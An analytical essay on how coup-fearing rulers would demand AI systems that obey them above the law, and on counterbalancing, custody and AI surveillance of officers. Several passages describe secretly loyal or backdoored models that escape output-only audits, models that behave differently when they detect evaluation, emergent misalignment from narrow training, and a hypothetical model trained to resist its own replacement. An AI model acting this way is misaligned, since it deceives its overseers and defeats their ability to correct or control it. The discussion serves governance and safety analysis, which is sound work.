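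Egorov and Sonin's reason applies only if the subordinate has aims of his own. Present AI models do not obviously have lasting ambitions, but training can produce a misaligned model, one with goals its developers or users did not intend. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that such a model inside a government agency can pose a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a disloyal employee. Agencies have not yet adapted their insider-threat programmes to this risk.

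Paine's argument applies most directly. A model can refuse unlawful orders without ambition, foresight or ties to the opposition. If it declines to remove names from the voter roll, the ruler loses its help when he needs it, just as he would if a colonel kept his troops in barracks. The ruler would regard this as defection even if the model could never take part in a coup, so we can expect him to care about refusals even in systems that have no weapons.

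If a ruler could verify that a model would always obey him, he would no longer face the trade-off. In the earlier example, he would get the able adviser's extra 20 without the danger. The gain might be largest for rulers like Amin, who had no deputy because he would have had to buy the man's loyalty. An obedient AI system would take no share of the spoils, and it would give an incompetent dictator the competent help that his own weakness had kept him from getting, although he would still need enough sense to use its advice.

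Verification is difficult, however, and may get harder as models improve. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* notes that models can detect when they are being evaluated. A model that can tell an exercise from an emergency may obey only in the exercise. Capability might therefore threaten the ruler much as it does in Egorov and Sonin's model, because good behaviour on ordinary days is weaker evidence of loyalty when the subordinate is better at reading the situation.

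Without verification, the ruler has to choose between the most capable model available and one he can inspect and retrain. These could be the same model if he builds it or gets a full copy, but many governments will be able to use the strongest models only through a supplier's network. Suppose the most capable model adds 20 to the value of his office, as the able adviser did, while a model under his own control adds 10 and is safe. He should take the capable one only if he thinks it has less than about an 8% chance of bringing him down. A ruler who has just survived a coup attempt may well put the chance higher.

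Retraining a model to obey the ruler does not verify that it will. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) describes an experiment in which models were trained on insecure code, and their answers then endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans by AI. Training for one narrow trait had changed others. Banerjee thinks later experiments give little reason to expect such accidents to be a major obstacle, but training a model to obey one man could still make it less predictable.

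McMahon and Slantchev's argument suggests that a ruler could instead use the best model and limit what it can access. The model might draft his economic plans but have no connection to weapons, personnel files or the guards' radio network. He would then benefit from its competence at less risk, so the access he gives a model is better evidence of trust than his decision to buy a powerful one.

### What he will ask for and what he will remove

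Because of the trade-off, the ruler will ask a supplier for a system that ranks his orders above everyone else's, including those of ministers, commanders and courts. He will also want to be able to retrain it without the supplier's permission, which in practice requires a copy of the weights and staff who know how to use them.

The ruler will try to suppress anything that makes the system answer to another authority, most obviously its refusal of unlawful orders. He would also want to remove duties to other institutions, such as settings that make the system keep records for an auditor, notify a court before it deletes evidence, or ask a legislature to approve emergency measures. A human official with such duties can say that the law left him no choice. A ruler who has dismissed officials for saying so is unlikely to buy software bound by the same duties.

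Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss this demand in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They say an AI system has "singular loyalty" if it openly obeys one person or a small group above the law and the institution it serves. They think even leaders who don't yet intend to seize power have an incentive to push for such systems, because obedient systems also serve their everyday goals.

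In one of their scenarios, a popular president plans to put AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they prioritise presidential directives, with only minimal checks for legality. The press protests and officials resign, but he goes ahead, and the courts permit it under pressure. In another scenario, a military buys robots during a crisis with a foreign rival and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody clearly decides which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots carry out the head of state's illegal orders.

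The second scenario is more useful for judging a request. A ruler can leave the law in the system's instructions, ask it to obey him as well, and keep vague which comes first. He can then benefit from whatever the system does when the two conflict. The vagueness may be an honest oversight, but it gives him much of what an explicit demand would, with less to explain in public.

Forethought's scenarios concern AI far more advanced than the systems of 2025, able to replace whole armies and ministries. The prediction about refusals does not require such advanced AI, because a fairly ordinary model that processes arrest warrants can refuse one or let it through. Forethought also expects opposing pressure, especially in government and the military, to make AI systems follow the law.

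One could object that a model that refuses unlawful orders protects the ruler. A coup is illegal, so the model should refuse to help a colonel plan one. It should also refuse if a plotter steals the ruler's password and orders the palace guard to stand down, whereas a system that obeys every order from the ruler's account would comply. A ruler who fears only his officers, and intends to stay within the law himself, should be content with a model that applies the law to everyone.

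This objection seems right to me and it narrows the prediction, because the ruler probably does not want all refusals removed.

The ruler wants the system to refuse unlawful orders from everyone except him. That exception does little to protect him from an ordinary coup, but it would be very useful in an executive coup. A request for it is therefore more worrying than a general complaint that a model refuses too much, which users of all kinds make.

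If the prediction is right, rulers who have recently faced a coup attempt will ask for AI that obeys them before the law more often than rulers who have not. Rulers will also accept weaker models near the palace than in the tax office, provided they can retrain the weaker ones. The central claim would be wrong if insecure rulers who could retrain their systems let them keep refusing illegal orders, including the rulers' own.

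### Why a ruler should fear his supplier

Singular loyalty is useful to a ruler only if the system is loyal to him. A system may instead have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve one institution while covertly serving somebody else. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy. A plotter has to recruit disloyal officers one at a time, but a single compromised model could become the basis of an entire AI workforce.

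Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest source of this risk, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. For a ruler, the supplier is like a general whose soldiers all come from his own village. The AI systems may follow the ruler's every order until the supplier tells them not to. If the supplier is foreign, the ruler also has to consider the supplier's government, which may have more interest in his fall than the company does.

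This fear strengthens the ruler's demand for a copy he can retrain and gives him a respectable reason for it. An elected government that intends to uphold its constitution should also want to know that its military software does not serve a company executive. Wanting to rule out secret control by others is therefore weak evidence of bad intentions, unless the government also wants software that will disregard the law.

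Some leaders may want AI systems that are secretly loyal to them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can possibly deal with open loyalties. An entrenched dictator has little to fear from any of these and can demand obedience openly. An elected leader who faces courts and journalists has more reason to be vague or to hide what he wants, so the lack of an open demand from him is less reassuring.

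### How serious is the danger in 2026?

Kwon and colleagues want technical researchers to prioritize research on secret loyalties. They report that experimental versions already exist and can escape audits that examine only a model's outputs. They also mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description matches Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok consulted Musk's stated views in July 2025. xAI called this unintended, according to *Five Things* (2026), a commentator's newsletter.

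The Grok case is weaker evidence of a secret loyalty than it appears, because Forethought's summary of the paper defines a secret loyalty as one that somebody intentionally caused, and xAI says nobody intentionally caused Grok's behaviour. The case still shows that a widely used model can favour its owner's opinions without users being told, which should worry a ruler who has bought an AI adviser from someone else.

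Banerjee expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk, probably within a few years. To cause catastrophic harm, an AI would have to hold the loyalty its hidden master intended, be able to conceal that loyalty, and be capable and well placed enough to act on it. Banerjee thinks AI already meets the first condition, or nearly does, and will meet the third once it can automate AI research. The second condition is the least certain, because overseers can watch a model far more closely than they can watch a human spy.

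Even so, Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, which can arise without anyone intending it. Each secret loyalty has a person behind it, so defenders can look for that person's instructions. The list of plausible culprits is also short, with roughly 25 people if it includes only senior officials and company leaders, or 500 to 2,000 if it also includes all the technical insiders. Catching a culprit once may stop him from trying again. The method used to create a loyalty might also help defenders recognise one, and models from different companies are unlikely to be secretly loyal to the same person.

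A reader of the essay questioned whether "loyalty" is the right word for systems that lack human continuity. A ruler can use the word in a fairly narrow sense, because he needs to know whom the system's actions will benefit in a crisis, and a system can reliably serve his enemy without feeling anything about either of them.

A more practical difficulty is that most of Banerjee's advantages belong to the developer. A government that buys a finished model normally cannot read the instructions the supplier's staff gave while making it. If the culprit runs the company, he may control those records himself. A well-run AI company may therefore be able to manage the danger much more easily than its customers can.

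Banerjee also hopes that the risk of getting caught will deter people from trying. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists the consequences as criminal prosecution for an insider, and diplomatic damage and possible sanctions for a state. But Egorov and Sonin's problem applies here too. A plotter who takes power with the help of a secretly loyal system will not face the old government's prosecutors, so deterrence depends on finding the loyalty before anyone uses it.

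A ruler who understands this may train his own models, or at least retrain the ones he buys. He then faces the loyalty-competence trade-off again when he chooses technicians, who must be skilled enough to do the work and loyal enough to do it unsupervised.

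## Demand for separate AI systems that check one another

A ruler who cannot fully trust any one model, supplier or technician can buy several AI systems and set them to check one another. Rulers have long done this with soldiers, as in the parallel forces Quinlivan describes. *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement* (Jin 2024) identifies this practice, called counterbalancing, as the most widely used form of coup-proofing. Researchers have tested it on decades of data, and it seems to make coup attempts fail more often without making them rarer.

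### How counterweights defeat coups

Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College, has studied counterbalancing in the most detail. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), she points out that many earlier studies looked at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, which makes it hard to tell whether counterbalancing kept them there. Quinlivan's study has this weakness. Her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) covers rulers who fell as well as those who survived. De Bruin used more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, including who supervised each force, how it was staffed and equipped, and where it was deployed.

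Those details matter because many armed bodies outside the army could not stop a coup. In the Hamilton College interview *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin says a counterweight must report to the regime independently of the military chain of command and have access to the places that plotters try to seize.

Her main finding is that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who have counterweights. One plausible reason is that separate forces make it harder for plotters to coordinate. Officers in a unified army often meet without arousing suspicion, but the leaders of rival forces rarely do, so plotters may have to announce a coup before they know who will support it.

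The other reason is that members of a counterweight could lose their rank or their jobs if a coup succeeds. The ousted ruler could use his old guard to retake power, so a new regime has good reason to demote or disband it. Plotters can promise the guards that their jobs are safe, but the guards have little reason to believe them and may fight the plotters instead.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that the second reason matters more. She closely studied sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, the guards' fear for their future, and the resistance it produces, was much more prominent in these cases than difficulty coordinating. Sixteen cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but they help show why soldiers fought. De Bruin also checked whether the size of the military could explain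 her statistical results, and found military strength only weakly related to either counterbalancing or coup success.

A guard can also help by making it harder for plotters to capture the ruler. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups from 1950 to 2017, found that coups are more likely to succeed when plotters capture the leader, and that capture seems less likely when he has already created a presidential guard as a counterweight.

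### How they provoke coups

Counterweights do not reduce the number of coup attempts. De Bruin finds that creating a new one raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. She argues that this is because army officers resent the new force and fear that it will replace them.

Ghana is the clearest example in Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups* (2020). President Kwame Nkrumah enlarged a regiment of presidential guards and sought parliament's permission for a new militia. He said the militia would help Rhodesia win independence, but it would also have been a separate force to counter the army. Army officers thought he was planning to abolish the army. In February 1966, while Nkrumah was on a trip to Vietnam and the chief of defence staff was in Addis Ababa, Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka moved his brigade towards the capital. The plotters quickly took the presidential palace, the defence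 ministry, the radio station and the post office.

The police commissioner, John Harlley, later justified the coup in a speech by complaining that Nkrumah had spent over half a million pounds a year on a private army and given it "the most modern and lethal weapons" while neglecting the national army.

The risk of a coup attempt seems to depend on the type of force. De Bruin finds that the risk rises after rulers create new militias or intelligence services, while new presidential guards and militarised police have no statistically significant effect. She also compares Ghana with three other countries whose rulers set up counterweights to the army in the 1960s and 1970s. The rulers of Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police without provoking a coup, while Mali's ruler created a militia and was overthrown. Ghana looks like an exception, since the presidential guards were a large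 part of the officers' complaint, but Nkrumah was also planning a militia at the time.

De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot show new counterweights cause coup attempts. Rulers who expect a coup are more likely to create a counterweight, and they are also more likely to face a coup whether or not they create one. So if a president bought AI-controlled drones for his guard and the army rebelled six months later, we could not conclude from the timing alone that the drones had provoked the rebellion.

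Counterweights can also make a coup bloodier. De Bruin (2016), in *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, notes that about a quarter of civil wars begin with splits in the security forces after a failed coup. She argues that this is most likely where several independent forces are stationed near the centres of power. Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but she finds in her book that the risk is higher when the ruler has an armed counterweight. She compares, for example, two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war.

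Many rulers manage to create new counterweights despite the risks. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how autocrats do so when their armies have just failed to overthrow them, drawing on recent work that finds timing essential. A failed coup could plausibly give a ruler an opportunity to create a counterweight, because he can arrest the officers most likely to object and the rest will want to look loyal. After the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, for example, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan purged the military and the public service. If this reasoning is right, AI suppliers should expect, in the months after a failed coup, requests for a separate system for the ruler's guard.

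### How strong is the evidence?

Other researchers have found a smaller effect, or none. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État*, tested 66 proposed causes of coups on monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011. Studies of coups control for very different sets of factors, and a result may appear only with one particular set. The researchers therefore ran more than three million regressions with different sets of these factors to see which proposed causes remained associated with coup attempts.

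They measured coup-proofing by the "effective number" of a country's military organisations, which depends on how many there are and how evenly matched they are. This measure was statistically significant in only 1.11% of the 32,564 regressions that compared countries within the same region, and in 25.52% of the 20,871 that compared each country with itself over time. Government crises were significant in about 97% or more of the regressions in both comparisons.

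The test is demanding, and Gassebner and his co-authors warn that a factor can fail it and still matter. In the regional comparison, the average estimated effect of coup-proofing was close to zero, but with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points a month. Coups are so rare that this test could not detect a 10% increase or decrease in the risk.

The study also measures only whether somebody attempts a coup, so it does not contradict De Bruin's finding that counterweights make attempts fail. In a review of her book, Gutmann writes that his own research left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and that her findings are consistent with this. He would like to see whether her results on coup success hold up with other measures of counterbalancing.

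His concern has some basis. Jin reports that Powell found no significant relationship between the effective number of ground combat organisations and either coup attempts or their outcomes. But Powell also found that having any paramilitary forces reduced both. Tobias Böhmelt and Ulrich Pilster found a relationship that changes direction when a country has about two equally strong military organisations.

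The evidence that counterweights help defeat coups is fairly good, although it depends on how researchers measure counterweights. The evidence that they deter attempts is weak. The same measurement problem arises in judging an AI purchase. The number of organisations or contracts is a poor guide to whether one organisation could stop another, and De Bruin's two requirements are a better one.

### What a ruler would ask for

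Compromising one model can affect every copy of it, so a ruler has as much reason to avoid depending on one AI system as on one army. The logic of counterbalancing therefore predicts that he will want to use several suppliers, give his guard a separate system, physically hold the model weights himself, and control who can run or change the models.

De Bruin's requirements suggest that the guard's system would take orders through a channel that bypasses the defence ministry and would control things that plotters need. In Accra in 1966, plotters needed a palace, a ministry, a radio station and a post office. Today they might need the palace gates, the telephone network, the state broadcaster's transmitters and the drones over the capital. A second AI model that drafts the president's speeches would not be a counterweight, even though it would add a supplier.

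Many governments use several suppliers to keep prices down or to avoid depending on one company, so a separate system for the guard is a better test of the prediction. The prediction would be weaker if rulers who had recently survived a coup attempt were content to let the guard, the army and the police share one system run by the defence ministry.

### Would one AI system resist another?

Separate AI systems may protect a ruler much less than separate armed forces do. In De Bruin's account, guards fight because they expect a new regime to disband them. They would not believe plotters who promised to keep them. An AI system has no career to protect, so plotters who get hold of the account that commands the guard's drones do not have to make such promises.

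Even an AI system loyal only to the ruler has to recognise who is giving the order. If it checks only for the right password, it will obey a colonel who has obtained it. A human guard who heard the colonel announce on the radio that he had taken power could work out what that meant for the guard regiment.

A developer could perhaps train a model to resist its own replacement, which would give it something like a guard's motive. But a model that resists replacement by plotters might also resist replacement by the ruler, so the ruler would be unwise to ask for this.

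The motive to defend the ruler will therefore have to come from people. If the officers who operate the guard's system owe their jobs to the ruler, they have the same reason to fight as any other guards, and the machines let a few of them do more. A supplier that depends on the ruler has a similar motive to keep his systems running and lock plotters out.

Without such people, separate systems can still make a coup harder to organise, because plotters have to take over each one. Such obstacles mattered less than the will to resist in the coups that De Bruin studied. Nobody has measured whether they matter more with software, but they might, because breaking into a second system can take skills and access that the plotters lack, whereas sounding out a second colonel takes only a conversation.

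The drawbacks of counterbalancing seem likely to carry over to AI systems more fully than the benefits. Army officers may well resent a guard that has better AI than they do, even though software does not resent a rival system. They could make much the same complaint about AI that Harlley made about modern weapons. A ruler can license software more quietly than he can recruit a brigade, which may help him avoid a reaction, but Ghana's officers also acted on rumours about what Nkrumah would do next. De Bruin's results suggest that a ruler would be safer giving the new system to a militarised police force than to a new militia.

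Automation could also make escalation more likely. Soldiers in rival units sometimes hesitate to shoot each other, which gives their commanders time to negotiate. Commanders whose drones fire immediately would have less time. This is speculation, but it is a reason to worry about separate armed AI systems around a capital even if each one works as its buyer intended.

### When separate systems fail together

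A second system adds less protection if the same event could compromise both. Suppose a ruler has two systems, and each has a 10% chance of being under somebody else's control in a crisis. If the risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 10% of 10%, or 1%.

Now suppose that half of each system's 10% risk comes from a shared cause, such as a hidden instruction in a model both systems were built from. This cause has a 5% chance of compromising both at once. Each system's total risk stays at 10% if the system also has about a 5.3% chance of being compromised separately when the shared cause is absent, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10. The chance that both are compromised is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3%. That is more than five times the 1% risk with independent systems, although neither system is less secure by itself.

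The table extends this invented example to three systems.

| Number of systems | All compromised, if independent | All compromised, with the shared cause | At least one compromised, if independent | At least one compromised, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 19% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27.1% | 19.2% |

A third system hardly helps, because the shared cause means there is always at least a 5% risk that all of them are compromised. The ruler would do better to make his two existing systems less alike. Cutting the shared risk from 5 percentage points to 1 would reduce the chance that both are compromised from 5.3% to about 1.8%.

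The last two columns show that having more systems gives plotters more targets to attack. Whether this matters depends on how the systems work together. If the palace gates open only when both systems agree, plotters must compromise both to get in. But if either system can order the drones to fire, compromising one is enough to use them.

If the systems must agree before acting, plotters can block the ruler's defence by compromising one of them. He might therefore require agreement only for orders that would help his enemies, such as an order for the guards to stand down, and let the guard's system act alone to defend him. This brings back the guardianship dilemma, because a system that can use force on its own to defend him can also use it against him.

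Dependencies that AI systems share can be hard to see from a list of contracts. Two companies may build their products on the same underlying model, rent space in the same data centre, or use the same contractor to install updates. If a government retrains one model separately for its army, police and guard, any hidden instruction in the original model that survives the retraining will be in all three systems. Banerjee's point that models from different companies are unlikely to be secretly loyal to the same person applies only if the companies developed their models separately.

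Separate human forces can also share a cause of disloyalty. De Bruin describes the plotters in Ghana as a coalition of Gã-Ewe officers from the military and the police. The two services were separate organisations, but ethnic ties connected the plotters across them.

A ruler who understood this would ask each supplier where its model came from, which computers it runs on and who can update it. He might pay more or accept a weaker system to get one that shares nothing with the army's. Insecure rulers who bought several products without asking about their origins would probably be copying a familiar practice without getting much of its protection.

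### Suppliers and custody

A ruler with two suppliers can give the army one company's system and the guard the other's, which is counterbalancing. Or he can give the same force both systems, so that one takes over if the other stops working.

Suppose each of two companies has an independent 10% chance of cutting the ruler off during a crisis. If the army and the guard each depend on a different company, there is a 19% chance that at least one force loses its system. If each force can switch between the companies, a force loses service only if both companies cut the ruler off, which has a 1% chance of happening. But a backup is expensive, because the second system needs the same data and connections to equipment, and operators who have practised with it. It also weakens the separation that counterbalancing requires, since each company then has access to both forces.

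Two companies based in the same foreign country are also unlikely to fail independently, because its government could order both to stop supplying the ruler on the same day. A ruler who fears sanctions would gain more from a second supplier in a rival of that country than from one in the same country.

A ruler can tolerate being cut off from some AI systems more than others. Losing the army's system during an army coup may even help him, but losing the guard's system would take away his protection when he needs it. He should therefore want custody of the guard's model most of all, even if he keeps renting the army's over a network. Coup-proofing would not explain why a ruler demanded copies of the models in his tax office but rented the one in his palace.

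Custody of the models prevents a supplier from withdrawing them, but it can create a new way for all the systems to fail together. If one palace office keeps the weights and passwords for every system, a disloyal administrator there can compromise them all, however many companies built them. The ruler can spread custody among several offices, but then each custodian controls a system that he could use against the ruler or hand to someone else. The ruler will probably choose the custodians from his own community of trust.

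The ruler may be tempted to keep a master password himself, but this would give plotters, who already have good reason to capture him, the added prospect of controlling his guard's machines. He could require a second person's approval to use the password, but that person could then refuse and leave him unable to command his own guard.

### Who commands each system

De Bruin studies traditional military coups and says explicitly that her book is not about executive coups. Her evidence therefore does not show whether separate forces restrain a leader who attempts an executive coup, and any claim about what several AI systems would do in that case is an inference.

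Suppose a country buys three AI systems from three unconnected companies, and the president's office holds the administrator accounts for all three. If he orders the removal of opposition voters from the electoral roll and one system refuses, his staff can give the job to another, so no single company's refusal can stop him. Having several suppliers also better protects him against one that wants to remove him from office.

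In the other country, the electoral commission controls the system that manages the roll, the courts control the system that processes warrants, and the army controls its own system. The president cannot move the commission's work to the army's system, which has no access to the roll. He needs the commission's staff to cooperate, and they can refuse even if their software would carry out his orders. Separate suppliers are a safeguard here, because a company that favoured the president could not give him control of all three institutions.

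The two countries could have identical contracts and still differ in who can give each system orders, retrain it, switch it off and replace the people who run it. The last of these powers is easy to overlook. If the president can replace the electoral commissioners, the judges and the army chief whenever he likes, he can take control of all three systems through those officials, however well separated the systems are.

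## Demand for AI that watches insiders and reports only to the ruler

A president who wants to replace the officials who would resist him has to identify them first. A dictator who fears a coup likewise has to identify disloyal officers, which is hard because plotters have good reason to praise him in public. Rulers use security agencies to find such people, but an agency chief who discovers a plot can keep quiet about it or join it.

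### Why rulers keep several security agencies

Quinlivan argues that a regime can fail simply because its security services do not do their work. A ruler therefore needs them to be loyal and active, and giving several agencies the same job helps with both. Quinlivan compares this to a market with many sellers of security and one demanding buyer. If only one agency watches the army, its chief can hide a plot fairly safely, but if three do, he has to worry that a rival will report both the plot and his silence.

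Syria under Hafez al-Asad did this extensively. Quinlivan lists nine security bodies: three civilian, four military and two in the parallel forces. One civilian agency, Political Security, had separate branches for political parties, students, and "surveillance and pursuit". General Intelligence, Military Intelligence and Air Force Intelligence could each work at home and abroad, so an agency's name did not reliably show whom it watched.

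Asad dealt with his subordinates mainly by telephone, and he usually made the calls. According to one account Quinlivan quotes, perhaps three or four security chiefs were allowed to call him. Each could reach him without going through a minister or a general, and no single chief controlled what Asad heard.

Iraq built a similar system after its only security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly seized power in 1973. Its Military Security Service was independent of the other agencies and had 5,000 people, enough to place agents in every formation and at every level of the army. The agencies also recruited informers among the groups the regime most depended on.

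### What AI makes cheaper

Reading everyone's messages used to take many people. Suppose 100,000 officers each send 30 messages a day, and one person can read 2,000 messages a day. The ruler would need 1,500 readers, all of whom would learn what the officers think of him. If the messages average 50 words and a language model costs one dollar per million words, the model can read the whole day's traffic for $150. These figures are invented, but the bill would be small for a government even if the price were a hundred times higher. A ruler who trusts few people may care more about needing fewer readers than about saving money.

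Software can also map who talks to whom. The leaders of rival forces rarely meet, so a series of calls between a brigade commander and a police commissioner would stand out. The calls might still be hard to interpret, because men who share ethnic ties, as Ghana's plotters did in 1966, would also have innocent reasons to talk.

A third job is comparing the agencies' reports. If Military Intelligence describes a brigade as quiet and Air Force Intelligence reports that its commander has been visiting other garrisons at night, an AI system can point out the conflict, which the ruler would otherwise have to notice himself or rely on a secretary to catch. The comparison is useful only if the agencies collect their information separately. If both run the same intercepted messages through the same model, their agreement is very little evidence that they are right.

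Quinlivan points out that plots need many messages, which allows a rough estimate of how much AI surveillance would help detect them. Suppose a plot takes 100 messages. If the agencies have a one in 1,000 chance of noticing each message, they discover the plot about 10% of the time. If AI raises that chance to one in 100, they discover it about 63% of the time. Plotters who know this will stop writing and meet in person, which is slower and keeps the conspiracy small. AI surveillance might prevent some coups this way even if it never catches a plotter.

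### Who may read the reports

The people who run such a system would know more about the officer corps than Kzar did. A ruler will therefore probably ask that the system send him its findings through a channel that neither the operators nor the defence minister can access, and that a separate system watch the operators.

He also has reason to keep the system's records from everybody else. A court could learn from a log of searches that he had ordered surveillance of its judges, and legislators could find grounds in it to impeach him. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may see enough of how he uses it to cut him off. He will probably ask for storage on his own premises, no access for the supplier, and the power to delete entries. He will also try to close any channel through which an operator could report abuse to a court, a legislature or the press, while keeping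 the lines that informers use to report to his office.

The ruler still needs full records to check on his own agencies, so the important details in a contract are who can read the log and who can erase it.

Even a complete log may be of little use to a court if nobody can explain the model's conclusions. A judge who could question an informer about what he saw can learn little from an unexplained risk score. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail how AI systems can enable authoritarianism*, an article about the study *From Democracies to Autocracies*, lists "obscuring accountability", greater reach and lower cost among the ways AI can make authoritarian practices worse.

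There is some indirect evidence that capable governments keep AI failures out of public view. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and, after controlling for the growth of the AI sector, found fewer publicly recorded AI failures in those with greater state capacity and digital administration. Niu suggests that officials there deal with failures internally. But capable governments may also have fewer failures, and counts of public incidents cannot easily distinguish between these explanations.

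The prediction is that rulers will hide the systems that watch their officers even from courts, legislators and inspectors who are not suspects. It would be false if rulers who had just survived a coup attempt let such bodies inspect those systems. Secrecy alone is weak evidence for the prediction, because all counter-intelligence services hide their work from the people they suspect.

### Fifty plotters among 100,000 officers

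Plotters are hard to find even with a very good detector, because they are so rare. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 officers are plotting. A detector that catches 95% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 48 plotters and 1,000 innocent officers, so fewer than 5% of the people it flags are guilty.

If the ruler runs the detector every month and its mistakes fall on different people each time, it will wrongly flag more than 11% of the loyal officers, or over 11,000 people, at least once within a year. The number would be lower if the detector kept flagging the same officers by mistake, and the ruler could correct those mistakes more easily.

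Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe the same problem in the surveillance of ordinary citizens and call it the autocrat's "calibration dilemma". Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and lowering that threshold catches more opponents but also flags more innocent people. The table applies this dilemma to the 100,000 officers, using invented error rates.

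| Share of plotters caught | Share of loyal officers flagged | Plotters missed | Loyal officers flagged | Plotters as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 5% | 1 | 4,998 | 1% |
| 95% | 1% | 2.5 | 1,000 | 4.5% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 15 | 100 | 26% |
| 40% | 0.01% | 30 | 10 | 67% |

At the strictest setting most of the people on the list are guilty, but 30 plotters remain free, and the arrests have warned them.

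One answer is to treat the list as a set of leads and give the flagged officers a second test. If that test were just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 45 plotters and 10 innocent officers would remain flagged. In practice the mistakes would often be related. For example, both tests may wrongly flag an officer who is hiding an affair or a smuggling business.

Human investigators could sort these cases out, but the coup might come before they finish. If each case needs four investigators for ten days, a staff of 500 would take about 12 weeks to clear the original list. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue more generally that human checks reduce the harm from errors but remove much of the speed that made automation attractive.

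Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that better AI will not remove the dilemma. It will remain as long as the detector makes any errors, but its severity depends on how many. If the detector caught 95% of plotters and wrongly flagged only one loyal officer in 100,000, its list of suspects would contain about 48 plotters and one loyal officer. Officers are also easier to monitor than citizens, because the state already has their files and controls where they live and work. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well at identifying known people in controlled settings.

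Their stronger arguments concern the data. People change their behaviour once they learn which signals attract attention, so past plotters are a poor guide to current ones. A detector also needs examples of real plotters, and no country has many. Since governments invent or exaggerate plots, as Powell and Thyne warn, some of the people recorded as plotters will be innocent people whom the ruler wanted to remove. A model trained on those records would learn to flag others like them.

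Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* offers evidence that repression makes data less informative, because people hide what they think. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a fuller abstract of the work, which reports an experiment with data on censorship in China. AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression, and its accuracy fell further in crises, when people revealed their real preferences. More data did not easily fix this. The experiment concerned censorship of the public, but officers have at least as much reason to hide their views. A ruler most needs to know those views during a crisis.

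The detector's mistakes can also reinforce themselves if the ruler retrains it on the arrests it led to. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) expects such loops to be much worse in authoritarian states, where fewer people can openly point out the errors, but presents this as plausible rather than tested.

### Finding the people who would refuse

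The base-rate problem gives much less protection to officials who would refuse an unlawful order, because there may be many of them. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 would refuse. The original detector, with its 95% and 1% rates, would name 9,500 of them and 900 others, so about 91% of the people it named would in fact refuse. Many people don't know what they will do until the order comes, and Egypt's generals in 2011 waited to see how the uprising went. Real accuracy would therefore probably be lower, but even a much worse detector could be useful to a ruler.

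Errors also do the ruler less harm if he only transfers the people on the list. Moving a loyal clerk to another office by mistake provokes less anger than arresting a loyal colonel. A leader preparing an executive coup can therefore set a low threshold for flagging people and move every official whose loyalty is in doubt away from the electoral roll before he gives the order. A government's request for a system that scores officials for loyalty or likely disobedience is therefore at least as worrying as a request for one that looks for plots.

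### When purges provoke coups

A ruler who arrests or dismisses everyone on the list may cause the coup he fears. Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, studied 114 autocracies between 1950 and 2004, in which 134 coups removed the leader. Purges were associated with a higher risk of a coup, and the risk rose with the number of purges. They argue that insiders who think a purge is unfair or unpredictable may see a coup as the last way to protect themselves. If the purge relied on a detector that flags 21 innocent officers for every plotter, insiders would have good reason to think it unfair or unpredictable.

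The link between purges and later coups is somewhat uncertain. The count of purges comes from newspaper reports and includes the jailing or execution of opponents outside the regime. Bove and Rivera found no statistically significant link between purges and coups one year later, but they did find one for coups two and three years later. Rulers may also purge because they already suspect a plot.

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers avoid much of the danger by choosing when to purge. In the model, officers have a chance *p*₁ of a successful coup now and *p*₂ later if the ruler leaves them alone. A purge of size *c* reduces the later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The officers tolerate the purge as long as waiting gives them at least as good a chance as acting now, so the largest safe purge is *c* = *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1.

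For example, if the officers' chance of a successful coup is 10% now and would be 30% next year, the ruler can cut next year's chance to 10% without provoking them. If it is 30% in both years, even a small purge gives them a reason to act immediately. Officers are often weakest just after a successful coup, because everyone has seen that enough armed men support the new ruler. Sudduth thinks a failed coup can have a similar effect.

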